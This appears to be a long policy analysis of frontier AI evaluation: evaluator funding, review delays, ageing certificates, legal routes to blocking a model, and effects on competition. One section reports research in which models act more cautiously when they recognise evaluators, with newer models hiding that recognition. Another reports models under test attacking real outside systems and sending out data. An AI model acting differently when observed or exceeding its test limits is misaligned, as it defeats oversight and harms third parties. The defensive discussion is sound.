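The two best-known government evaluators have very different resources. The UK's AI Security Institute lists funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Its US counterpart, CAISI, has $10 million a year, about an eighth as much, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the UK institute, nearly twice its annual budget.

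If CAISI spent its entire $10 million on audits, it could pay for roughly 17 to 33 a year at AAL-1, or at most ten at AAL-2, at the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate. That would leave nothing for research or new tests.

UK AISI has had to supplement ordinary civil service pay to recruit technical staff. A September 2026 job advertisement for its *Misuse Red Team* offers most recruits between £65,000 and £145,000. At the top level, £74,605 is base salary and £70,395 is a "technical allowance". Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that the institute has attracted leading specialists even though private companies pay more. Developers can also offer shares, which a government can't match. UK AISI competes by offering early access to models, plenty of computing power and direct influence on policy.

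Private evaluators can set their own salaries, but they recruit from the same small group. Brundage and colleagues would bar experts who own shares in a developer from leading an audit of it, but let them help with narrow technical tasks if they disclose the shares. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, but few evaluators could afford that for each client. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor hire specialists as needed, which is more realistic.

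### How long evaluators get

Developers publish system cards with most new models, describing each model's abilities and risks. Brundage and colleagues found that the cards often leave out details such as how long outside testers had, and sometimes don't name the testers. Where the time is public, it is usually short. METR had ten business days to test Claude Opus 5.5, and CAISI had less than two weeks for its further tests of GPT-5.6, whereas an AAL-2 audit would take several months.

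Longer reviews are expensive for a developer with a finished product, and they also delay the next model in line. Suppose one evaluator tests models one at a time and can finish an average of *μ* a month, while developers submit an average of *λ* a month. The average wait before testing begins is

*W* = *λ* / (*μ*(*μ* − *λ*)).

If the evaluator can finish two models a month and developers submit one a month, the average wait, *W*, is 1/(2 × 1), or half a month. If developers submit 1.8 a month, *W* is 1.8/(2 × 0.2), or 4.5 months.

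| Models submitted per month | Share of time the evaluator is busy | Average wait before testing |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50% | 0.5 months |
| 1.5 | 75% | 1.5 months |
| 1.8 | 90% | 4.5 months |
| 1.9 | 95% | 9.5 months |

The test itself adds another half a month on average. The wait rises steeply because the evaluator can't use idle weeks to test models that haven't arrived yet. When it is busy 90% of the time, a few long tests or a cluster of new models creates a backlog that takes months to clear.

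The formula makes several assumptions:

- Models arrive at random, independently of each other and at a steady average rate.
- Testing times are random too, and follow an exponential distribution, in which most tests are fairly short and a few are very long.
- The evaluator takes models in order of arrival, and no developer gives up.
- The evaluator can finish more models than developers submit (*λ* < *μ*), and the system has run long enough to settle down.

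The actual wait could be shorter or longer than this estimate. If every test took exactly half a month, the average wait at 1.8 submissions a month would halve to 2.25 months. But developers often release models in response to each other, so submissions would cluster and the wait would be longer.

A testing rate of two a month is plausible. CAISI had completed about 40 evaluations by May 2026, which averages about two a month since its first agreements in August 2024, though it may have worked on several at once.

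A second evaluator sharing the same queue would cut the 4.5-month wait to about four days. Each evaluator would then be busy only 45% of the time, which a finance ministry might see as waste. Licensed private auditors have an advantage here because more firms can enter when demand grows, though training new specialists takes time.

A deadline makes the shortage harder to see but does not fix it. Under the voluntary 30-day review in the American order, no developer would wait 4.5 months, but an overloaded evaluator would start late and run fewer tests to report on time. Evaluators should therefore publish how long they spent on each model, so that outsiders can see when reviews are becoming superficial.

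### Why a certificate ages

A new tool, a looser filter or a change in which model handles which requests can alter the risk even if the underlying model stays the same. For example, a certificate issued at Fable 5's launch would not have covered the classifier that Anthropic added before the model's return.

Tests also become less useful once most new models score close to the maximum, because they can't show which model is more dangerous. Forecasts of when this will happen have been poor. UK AISI measures a model's cyber ability by the length of the tasks it can complete on its own, in human working time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At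 the newer rate, task length would grow nearly sixfold in a year, compared with less than threefold at the older one.

Some findings become less alarming as other models catch up. Officials may restrict a model because it offers attackers something they can't get elsewhere. UK AISI found that two recent open models performed about as well in cyber tests as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, that gap was six to ten months. A restriction based on a model's unique ability might therefore serve little purpose half a year later.

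The most awkward problem is that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit research group, gave models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but models were more cautious and reasoned at greater length when the person appeared to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that such recognition is no longer visible in newer models. Evaluators can't correct for changes in behaviour that they don't detect, so even a recent certificate may describe only how the model acts for evaluators.

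### One version or continuous monitoring

A certificate for one version of a model is clear and costs little, but it may soon be out of date. Suppose a developer makes an important change every two months on average, at random times. The chance that a certificate still describes the product after *t* months is then e^(−*t*/2), which is 61% after one month and 5% after six. A company with a yearly certificate would sell the certified version for only about two months of the year on average.

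Brundage and colleagues propose "live" certification. Each certificate would list the model version, safeguards and form of release it depends on, and would lapse or lose status if any of these changed materially. Evaluators would examine things that change slowly, such as company culture, once or twice a year, review each major release or serious incident, and use software to monitor continuously for changes in how the model behaves.

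There is still no agreed definition of a material change. If every small adjustment suspends a certificate, developers may put off useful safety fixes, but if few changes suspend it, the certificate is no better than a yearly one. Monitoring also requires permanent access to a company's systems, and perhaps to users' conversations, which raises privacy problems that a test on a stored copy doesn't.

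Chiodo recommends sampling a model when it doesn't appear to be under observation. Steinhardt objects that checking random conversations doesn't reveal new problems before they happen. Both are right, so a sound system needs in-depth tests before release and monitoring afterwards. Government institutes and licensed auditors with long contracts could do the monitoring, but an evaluator that a developer invites for two weeks before each launch can't.

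### Security of the evaluator

Evaluators have to protect models without safeguards, unreleased test questions and companies' secrets from theft. Government agencies with classified facilities have the most experience of this, and a small non-profit would struggle to resist a foreign intelligence service. If the model stays on the developer's machines, the evaluator holds less that could be stolen, but the developer may find it easier to watch the tests.

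Models can also cause harm during a test. In 2026, several developers and UK AISI found that models under test had acted against real outside targets. UK AISI discovered its incident on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems, according to the institute's *Incident Report*.

UK AISI had given the models access to the open internet because a model without it may fail at tasks that it could complete in real use, and an artificial network may make it easier for the model to detect that it is being tested. But open access also lets a capable agent act against people who never agreed to take part. Evaluators can give the agent a private copy of the websites and services it needs, block all other connections by default, and have staff ready to stop the run. If a test requires the open internet, a second team should approve the exact connections first and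 watch the traffic live.

Anyone who licenses or accredits evaluators should inspect these controls before approving an evaluator for dangerous tests. UK AISI is among the best-funded evaluators in the world and still had to strengthen its controls after an incident, so a new private auditor with a handful of staff is unlikely to get them right without help. A government could run a few secure test sites for approved auditors to use, which would also save each auditor the cost of building its own.

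## From a test result to a blocked release: authority, appeal and accountability

Suppose the evaluators in the imaginary 30-day review finish a week early and report that the model helps a novice break into an ordinary company's network. The developer disputes the finding and wants to release on schedule. Whether the developer can do so depends on which of five rules applies.

| Rule | Who has to prove what | How soon it can stop the release | How the developer can fight it | What the public can do |
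|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication only | The government, that the developer published something false | It can't | Defend the statement in court | Read the report and complain |
| Duty to correct | The evaluator or agency, that the safeguards are inadequate | Weeks | Contest the correction | Press officials to enforce it |
| Refusal of a certificate | The developer, that the model meets the standard | At once | Appeal against the refusal or the delay | Contest a certificate, if a court will hear the case |
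| Agency order | The agency, that the model is dangerous, with the full argument often coming later | Hours or days | A hearing, then a court | Ask the agency to act |
| Court order | The government, that the model is dangerous, before the order | Days or weeks | Argue before the judge, then appeal | Ask the agency to go to court |

### Publication only

Most American law on frontier AI works this way today. New York's rule, in the State Senate's text, requires a large developer to write a safety framework, comply with it and publish it. An office in the state's financial regulator oversees the rule. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the think tank CSIS, found similar duties in state and international rules.

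The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill of July 2026, would extend the rule nationwide. A developer would have to publish the results of its risk assessments by the day it deploys a model. It could still release a model that did badly, unless its own framework forbids this. The government could seek up to $1 million a day for a false statement about the results, but would have to prove that the developer knew it was false.

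Outsiders would have few ways to check. Developers may black out trade secrets and security details as long as they explain why. If a licensed auditor's report has too many redactions, a state or federal attorney general can object, and the Commerce Department must rule within 30 days. Ordinary citizens can't start that process. The bill also exempts these reports from freedom-of-information requests. Anyone may report a safety incident to the department, which must review developers' reports but need not review the public's.

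Publication does create some legal risk for a developer whose statements conflict with each other or with its conduct. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to check that their voluntary commitments are consistent with what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. A developer that had promised to hold back dangerous models and then released this one might face a lawsuit for misleading customers, but only long after the novice had got into the network.

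### A duty to correct

The FRONTIER Act comes close to this rule for the largest developers. Within 30 days of a critical report by a licensed auditor, the Commerce Department would have the auditor's opinion of the developer's planned response.

If the auditor thinks the response is inadequate, the developer can apparently carry on anyway. The bill penalises a developer for responding late, misrepresenting its response or denying the auditor access, but lists no penalty for declining the advice. It also requires officials to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", but the phrase appears in a list about licensing auditors, so it probably concerns the auditors' own failings.

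The government could still block the model, but only for an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. If 1,000 novices each used the model to do $5 million of damage in separate attacks, the total would be $5 billion, but no single attack would come near the threshold. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary on the bill, complains that officials would see a lot but could act only on large events.

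House plans from November 2026 would close this gap by letting officials order corrections. They would also preserve stricter state laws, reversing earlier House texts. The June discussion draft included a three-year ban on state laws about model development, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*. Industry, civil society and labour groups opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The November plans came in the same month as the midterm elections, which WilmerHale expects to bring more congressional oversight of AI companies.

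The power to order a repair needs its own burden of proof. If officials had to show an imminent catastrophe before using it, this power would add nothing to the power to block. The EU's AI Act sets a lower bar. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk when an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about it. The Commission may hold talks first, and it can fine a developer that ignores the request. A lower bar makes sense for corrections because a mistaken order to strengthen a filter does much less harm than a mistaken ban.

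The drawback of preserving state law is that a developer could meet federal requirements and still fail to meet those in Illinois. But it would also let a state act when federal officials had the power to order a correction and chose not to use it.

### Refusing a certificate

Here the developer has to prove its case, so if the evaluators can't tell whether the safeguards work, the model stays off the market, whereas under the other rules it goes on sale. A developer can ask a court to overturn an unreasonable refusal or to make a slow agency decide, but a lawsuit could easily outlast the model's commercial life.

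No American law requires a safety certificate for frontier models, and the June 2026 executive order rules out mandatory licensing. A 2025 Senate bill would require developers to take part in an Energy Department testing programme, but not to pass it. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, nobody could deploy a covered model, even as open source, without complying with the programme, and the penalty would be at least $1 million a day. A developer could still submit a model, get a terrible result and release it lawfully.

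The FRONTIER Act has an even weaker form of permission. To develop or operate a frontier model, large developers would have to pay a fee and file an ownership statement, which includes nothing about safety, or face a penalty of $10,000 a day.

A true certificate rule would be hard to apply today. Probably no model is fully resistant to jailbreaks, so the regulator would first have to define an acceptable failure rate. Most risks have no agreed rate.

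### An agency order

Under section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model directly. In the imaginary case events could move quickly:

1. The licensed auditor decides that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk and has 72 hours to tell the Secretary.
2. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which binds the developer as soon as it receives the document. The developer gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close.
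3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days. A final order needs a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only on a fresh finding.
4. The developer can demand an expedited hearing, where the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to the federal courts in Washington, D.C.

Defying an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful defiance would be a crime, according to the summary by Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The Secretary could also issue a narrow order that suspends access only for one group of users, or only for versions without a particular safeguard.

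This is much fairer than what happened to Fable 5 in June 2026, because the developer would learn the reasons for the order and how to get it lifted. But Anthropic's main defence then, that other models could do the same, might not work under this bill. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can easily find elsewhere, but not if the only other source is another AI model. A separate clause limits the definition to help with weapons that is "not publicly available", and a court would have to decide whether help from a rival's chatbot is publicly available.

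The bill also discourages the Secretary from publishing methods for judging the danger, because once they are published, the order must include a technical assessment that applies them. A Secretary who has published none can skip the assessment. The Secretary must consult the new Under Secretary for AI Security but needn't agree with this official, so a politician makes the final decision.

The government already has a faster and rougher tool. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) describes the June action as an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company that it needs an export licence. Such a letter can take effect immediately, and federal law exempts most export control decisions from the usual court review.

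Courts can sometimes help a developer challenge other executive action. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #71* reports that Anthropic sued after the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk in early March 2026, and that a judge soon suspended one of the two designations. Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026) reports that a court had struck down the blacklisting by early September. Six months is quick for litigation, but several generations of models appeared during that time.

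The public has much weaker rights than the developer. The Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that judges should generally not review an agency's decision not to act. If the Secretary ignored the auditor's warning, the companies whose networks were at risk probably couldn't force an order. Congress would receive a copy of each order and regular reports on how the Secretary used the power. These would make overuse easier to detect than neglect.

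### A court order and Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 *Politico* published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the draft never names the company. But Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, later defended the bill in public. The 37-page draft was unfinished, with an empty findings section and blanks for some of the penalties.

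Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court in Washington to block a model, and the court could suspend it for an initial 45 days. The department would need to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, adds that no other agency or official could suspend a model. Her list of grounds for blocking a model omits automated AI research, the fourth danger in Amodei's June proposal.

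The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who noticed that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale.

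A small calculation shows how much this omission could matter. Let a suspension cost *C* and a disaster cost *L*, and let *p* be the chance that the suspension would prevent the disaster. Blocking the model is worthwhile when

*pL* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/*L*.

If the suspension costs $1 billion and the disaster $50 billion, the government should block the model whenever *p* exceeds 2%. A judge who followed only the draft's list would look closely at *C* and might hear little about *L*. The draft requires the government to prove a risk, not that a disaster is more likely than not. But the word "imminent" could push a cautious judge towards the higher standard, and a judge who wanted *p* above 50% would leave on sale a model with an expected cost of up to $25 billion.

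Critics also objected that evaluators would register with the department and certify their own competence, with no licence and no public standards. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The draft would override state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, and Hashim reports that it would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models over catastrophic risks. Because the department could never set standards for evaluators or for safe models, only Congress could tighten the rules.

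*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Cimino's answer at length. Cimino said that the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse, so a court should apply "a meaningful standard". He compared the plan to emergency powers over workplace and chemical hazards and said that it left export controls in place. He promised to rewrite the part on state law to make clear that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and regulating a developer's ability to shut a model down. He accepted that it was probably time to look again at the risk thresholds, but offered only more discussion on the burden of proof.

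Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI policy, replied that officials should be able to take a dangerous model down first and argue afterwards, because some AI accidents would be irreversible. According to the news service Newsquawk, Anthropic had already objected in July to giving the department an ongoing injunction power in a bill that three senators had nearly agreed on. Its experience with Fable 5 explains the objection, though the company would also profit from a rule that made its models hard to suspend.

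The comparison with workplace safety supports the critics more than Anthropic. A judge can issue an emergency order against an employer without hearing the employer first, but the order can last no more than five days. Congress could combine the two plans for AI. The Secretary could suspend a model for a few days, and a judge who owed the Secretary no deference would then decide whether to continue the suspension. A mistaken order would delay the developer by days instead of months, and the network's owners would have some protection in the meantime.

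### What a private body may decide

The US Constitution limits how much of this power Congress can give to an industry body or a private auditor. Federal courts let a private organisation help an agency if the agency supervises it and makes the final decisions. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy programme that a private company helps run, partly because the Federal Communications Commission makes those decisions.

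The most relevant case for an AI regulator is *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, which the federal appeals court in Washington decided in November 2024. FINRA had ordered Alpine, a brokerage, to stop certain practices. It then accused the firm of violating the order thousands of times and began expedited proceedings to expel it. Expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC reviewed the case, and Alpine would probably have gone out of business while waiting for that review.

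The court ruled that this was probably an unconstitutional delegation of government power. It barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had a chance to review the decision, but allowed FINRA to continue its own hearing. The ruling was preliminary and did not affect FINRA's power to write rules, inspect firms and impose fines. One judge would have stopped the proceedings altogether.

Hassabis's Standards Body could have a similar problem once its tests became mandatory. If a failed test automatically kept a model off the American market, a private organisation would be making a decision that could ruin a developer with only one product. The court's reasoning was about expulsion from an industry, so a short delay might be allowed, but a careful legislator wouldn't rely on that. Instead, an official could confirm each refusal within a day or two. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft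 largely avoid the problem because private auditors only report, and a Secretary or judge decides.

### Who could supervise it

Bodies other than the SEC could supervise an AI regulator, as two organisations show. The Treasury's proposal to put such a regulator under the SEC encouraged a claim in the press that only the SEC could do this.

The National Futures Association has regulated firms that trade futures and other derivatives since 1982, under the oversight of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a federal agency. It can generally put a new rule into force ten days after submitting it, unless the agency decides to review the rule. FINRA usually waits about 45 days. A ten-day system would let an AI body revise its tests every quarter, though a busy agency might let bad rules through.

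The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces reliability standards for the companies that run the power grid, under the supervision of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. Its standards bind American companies only after the commission approves them. NERC can also impose penalties, but by law a penalty can't take effect until at least 31 days after NERC notifies the commission, which can review it. This delay protects companies from the kind of harm that Alpine faced, but it would be too long for the imaginary AI model, so an official would have to make any emergency decision.

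Each of these bodies has binding powers because Congress passed a law for its industry. The SEC's law covers securities firms, so the SEC, like the energy commission, has no authority over an AI developer's models. The president could ask companies to join an SEC-supervised body, but only Congress could require them to join.

### Four sources of legitimacy

People may accept a decision that costs them money or exposes them to danger because the body that made it has legal authority. They may also accept it because the procedure was fair, because somebody represented them when the body wrote its rules, or because the body has been right before.

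| Institution | Legal mandate | Fair procedure | Representation | Good results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency | Strong under a statute, weak under an improvised order | Good where a law requires reasons and appeals | Through elected politicians, who can also interfere | Some problems found before release, but no long record |
| Industry-funded body | None, unless Congress grants one | Depends on its charter | Strong for members, uncertain for everyone else | Mixed in finance and nuclear power |
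| Licensed auditors | Through the licence | Developers can answer findings, people at risk usually can't | Almost none | Good in Gujarat after the payment rules changed |
| International body | Only in states that join | Depends on the agreement | Governments, often led by the most powerful | Hard to measure |

Results are the least useful of the four at the start, because a lenient evaluator and a strict one may have identical records until the first disaster. A new AI evaluator therefore has to rely mainly on the other three, however skilled its testers are.

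A strong source of legitimacy doesn't always make up for a weak one. The Commerce Department may well have had the legal authority to act against Fable 5, but a developer that never saw the evidence still had reason to complain. FINRA has a legal mandate and detailed procedures, but its critics still think it favours the firms that fund it.

Public representation is weakest with licensed auditors. The FRONTIER Act would let the public comment on the regulations for licensing auditors, but gives it no say on their test plans. Each auditor would submit a plan to the Under Secretary setting out its actual tests. An agency could publish a shortened version of each plan for comment without revealing the test questions.

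### Should government write the standards?

On 16 September 2026, 20 organisations wrote to the Senate's leaders to demand binding safety standards from "the government, not AI companies". ARI (2026), the advocacy group that published the letter, signed it alongside groups including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies. The signatories also wanted mandatory independent audits and a federal minimum that states could exceed. They mainly cited incidents that summer in which models attacked outside systems. They argued that companies' voluntary commitments reach only as far as the companies allow.

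The signatories' strongest arguments are about mandate and representation. How much help with a cyberattack society should tolerate from an AI model is a political question, and voters can't remove an AI developer's executives.

Defenders of private standard-setting can fairly reply that the United States has relied on privately written standards for most of its industrial history, and that a 1995 law tells federal agencies to use standards from private consensus bodies where practical. Private experts can write the technical text while the government decides whether it becomes law. An agency that wrote all the standards itself would need specialists it can't easily hire. Its standards could also change with each administration, which is a serious worry after a year in which the White House removed CAISI's director within days.

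NERC's history supports parts of both arguments. Its standards were voluntary in August 2003, when a blackout cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Investigators found that companies had violated several of the standards. The voluntary system had failed, as the coalition would expect, and Congress responded in 2005 by making the standards enforceable. But it left the industry's body to write them rather than giving the job to government engineers.

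The energy commission can send a standard back but can't rewrite it, so it depends on the industry for the text. But it can order NERC to write one, and did so in March 2014, 11 months after gunmen badly damaged an electrical substation in California. NERC delivered a physical security standard within its 90-day deadline, and the commission then took about six months to approve it. An AI law could copy the power to order a standard by a fixed date, set a deadline for the supervisor too, and let the supervisor write the standard itself if the private body failed to produce an adequate one.

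## How evaluation can keep new competitors out

A start-up that has to meet the same safety standard as OpenAI has less money, fewer staff and no older models to sell while it waits for a verdict. Evaluation can therefore reduce competition even if nobody intends it to. Sometimes it should, because a newcomer whose model would help people build biological weapons ought to stay off the market. The problem lies in costs that newcomers bear whether or not their models are dangerous. They take five forms:

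- fees and staff time;
- delay before release;
- uncertainty about what the standard requires;
- the risk that secrets reach a competitor;
- customers who insist on a certificate that the law does not require.

### Fees and staff

Suppose a full evaluation costs $5 million, well above Brundage and colleagues' estimates for a basic audit. A developer with $50 million in annual revenue would pay 10% of it, and one with $50 billion would pay 0.01%. If each released four models a year and had to have them all evaluated, the shares would be 40% and 0.04%.

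Real fees would probably be less uneven, because a large company gives an auditor more to examine. Financial audits in the United States are an example. After the Enron fraud, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires public companies to assess their internal financial controls but generally requires only the larger, established ones to have an outside auditor check the result. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2006 that companies worth $75 million or less had paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue in 2004, while those worth more than $1 billion had paid 13 cents. The small companies' share was about nine times as large, compared with a thousand times in the $5 million example.

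Peter Iliev isolated the law's effect in *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010) by comparing similar companies on either side of a threshold. Those with slightly more than $75 million in publicly traded shares had to comply years before those with slightly less. Compliance roughly doubled audit fees and lowered the market value of small companies. These audits resemble the ones in the White House accord because an outsider checks the company's controls. But they became cheaper after 2007, when regulators let auditors concentrate on the largest risks, so first-year costs don't reliably predict long-term costs.

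Training cost is also a better measure than revenue for AI start-ups, which often raise and spend billions of dollars before they sell much. If a rented chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. The largest run with a public estimate is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, according to Our World in Data.

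| Operations in the training run | Rough cost of the run | A $5 million evaluation as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | $14 million | 36% |
| 10^26 | $140 million | 3.6% |
| 9.4 × 10^26 | $1.3 billion | 0.4% |

Newer chips do the same work for less money, which would raise these percentages. Counting what developers also spend on salaries, data and failed experiments would lower them, probably by more. A fee of $5 million would hardly deter anyone who can afford to compete at the frontier. It could deter a company that trains much smaller models, if the law required the same evaluation for those models.

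Staff time is harder to replace than money, because the people who can answer an evaluator's questions are usually the ones building the next model. If an evaluation occupies five researchers for a month, a start-up with 50 researchers loses 10% of its research capacity that month, while a developer with 5,000 loses 0.1%.

Modest compliance costs can do much more damage when products are cheap to make. Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019 in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022). When the GDPR, Europe's privacy law, took effect midway through that period, about a third of the available apps left the store, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Janssen and colleagues estimated that the law reduced the value consumers got from apps by about a third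 in the long run, not counting any benefit from better privacy.

The law affected apps worldwide at the same time, so the researchers had no unaffected group to compare them with, and some apps might have disappeared anyway. The result is a poor guide to how frontier developers would respond, because a model that cost $140 million is harder to abandon than an app that earns nothing. It applies better to the thousands of small teams that adapt existing models. A law requiring each of them to commission an evaluation could easily halve their number.

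### Delay

If a model sells well for six months before a better one replaces it, a 30-day wait cuts that time by a sixth. A developer that expected to earn $50 million a year from the model would lose about $4 million, nearly as much as the evaluation fee.

This calculation assumes that only one developer waits. If competitors' next models also wait 30 days, the better model arrives 30 days later too, and the sales window is again six months. Unequal waits therefore harm competition more than long but equal ones. An established developer can show evaluators early versions during training, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, and lose little time at the end. A newcomer without such a relationship may start the process only when its model is finished, and may then wait months if evaluators are busy.

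Even when every company waits equally long, the delay hurts a company with only one product more than a company with several. OpenAI can keep selling its previous model while it waits. A start-up with $30 million in the bank that spends $10 million a month will use up a third of its money during a 30-day wait.

### An unclear standard

The White House framework of August 2026 doesn't clearly define which models it covers, and this uncertainty can put smaller companies at a disadvantage. Ramkumar (2026) reports in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that people familiar with the framework expected it to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while SpaceX and Meta might not have to take part. Industry executives also thought it risky to skip the voluntary review, particularly if safety concerns about the model arose later. A company with a large Washington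 office can ask officials what they have in mind, but a smaller one has to guess and could lose its only product if it guesses wrong.

The best evidence on this comes from medicine. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), Ariel Stern studied how long American regulators took to approve high-risk medical devices. The first company with a new type of device waited 7.2 months (34%) longer than those that followed with similar ones. Stern estimated that a delay of this length adds at least 7% to the cost of bringing such a device to market. Technical novelty explained little of the difference. Approval times fell substantially once the regulator had published objective guidelines for a type of device, which suggests that much of the delay came from officials working out how to judge such devices. Small companies were also less likely to be first in a new market, as one would expect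 if they found the long wait harder to finance.

Medical device makers need approval by law, and their products sell for years, so the 7.2-month delay can't be assumed to apply to a voluntary 30-day review. The pattern may even favour newcomers in AI. Established developers usually reach a new capability first, so they would face the delay while evaluators worked out how to test it, and a follower would find the test ready. The exception is a newcomer with an unusual design, such as a model whose reasoning evaluators don't know how to read. Publishing the criteria would help in both cases and cost far less than hiring more evaluators.

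### Secrets

A thorough evaluator sees how a developer trains its models, which is often what competitors most want to know. For this reason, even Anthropic, one of the strongest companies in the industry, insisted on redacting most of the evidence behind METR's assessment. A start-up whose only advantage is one clever training method has more to lose from a leak and less power to negotiate over redactions. The specialist who audits it may also take a job with a larger competitor soon afterwards.

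The FRONTIER Act, the July 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give developers' secrets some protection. A developer could require its yearly compliance auditor to work on the premises and forbid copying documents or taking notes. Security rules for the licensed auditors who examine the largest developers would have to be narrowly tailored to protecting secrets.

One disclosure requirement in the bill would burden young companies more. A privately held developer would have to tell the Commerce Department about everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or did in the previous five years, while a publicly traded one would name only owners of 50% or more. Securities law already requires large shareholders of public companies to identify themselves, so the difference is smaller than it looks. But investors who want to stay anonymous might avoid a start-up that was about to come under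 the rule.

### Certificates that customers demand

A voluntary test can become compulsory in practice if buyers insist on it. PYMNTS's *White House AI Tests Could Become a New Trust Signal for Banks* (2026) predicts that banks and other regulated companies will treat the government's review as something close to a seal of inspection. Banks' risk officers have a reason to do so, because they are unlikely to be blamed for choosing a model that the government has examined. Many software start-ups already pay for an accountant's report on their data security that no law requires, because large customers won't sign a contract without one.

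The American review would put open models at a further disadvantage if their developers had no way to take part. They would avoid the cost of the test but couldn't obtain the seal even if they were willing to pay. Letting them volunteer their models for review would solve this.

### How a certificate can help a newcomer

The same certificate can open a market to a company that nobody has heard of. Suppose a bank gains $10 million if it buys a safe model and loses $40 million if it buys an unsafe one. If it thinks the model is safe with probability *p*, buying makes sense when

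10*p* ≥ 40(1 − *p*), or equivalently *p* ≥ 0.8.

The bank is 95% sure that a famous developer's model is safe and 60% sure that an unknown developer's model is, so without a test it buys only from the famous developer. Suppose both models pass a test that 90% of safe models pass. A strict version of the test also passes 20% of unsafe models, and a lenient version passes 60%. After the unknown developer's model passes the strict version, the bank's confidence that it is safe rises to (0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2), or 87%.

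| What the bank knows | Confidence in the famous developer | Confidence in the unknown developer |
|---|---|---|
| No test result | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Passed the lenient test | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Passed the strict test | 0.99 | 0.87 |

The unknown developer gains a customer by taking the strict test, but if it takes the lenient one, it pays a fee and stays below 0.8. Newcomers with good models should therefore want strict evaluators, while the famous developer gains little from either test. The bank also has to know how strict the test was, but PYMNTS notes that the administration has not released its testing metrics.

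There is some evidence that certificates work this way. Ann Terlaak and Andrew King followed American factories for 11 years in *The Effect of Certification with the ISO 9000 Quality Management Standard* (2006). Factories grew faster after certification, and better operations did not explain the growth. The effect was larger in industries where buyers found it harder to learn about suppliers. The same difficulty exists in AI, where few customers can check a model's safeguards themselves. But ISO 9000 certifies a factory's management system, so the growth is evidence that buyers trusted the certificate, not that the products were better.

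A widely accepted certificate can also replace many separate tests. This is the main reason *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* gives for expecting standardised evaluations to help new entrants. But the certificate saves money only if it replaces enough tests. If each bank's own review costs a developer $50,000 in staff time, a $5 million certificate pays for itself only after 100 customers. A start-up with ten would spend less on the separate reviews. Certification will help start-ups only if their fee is much lower or somebody else pays part of it.

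### Size tiers

Exempting small companies is the simplest remedy. The FRONTIER Act divides developers into three tiers and adds up their revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months, including those of affiliated companies.

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any, but the developer has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model, report serious incidents |
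| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish a safety framework, register, pay a fee and undergo a yearly audit |
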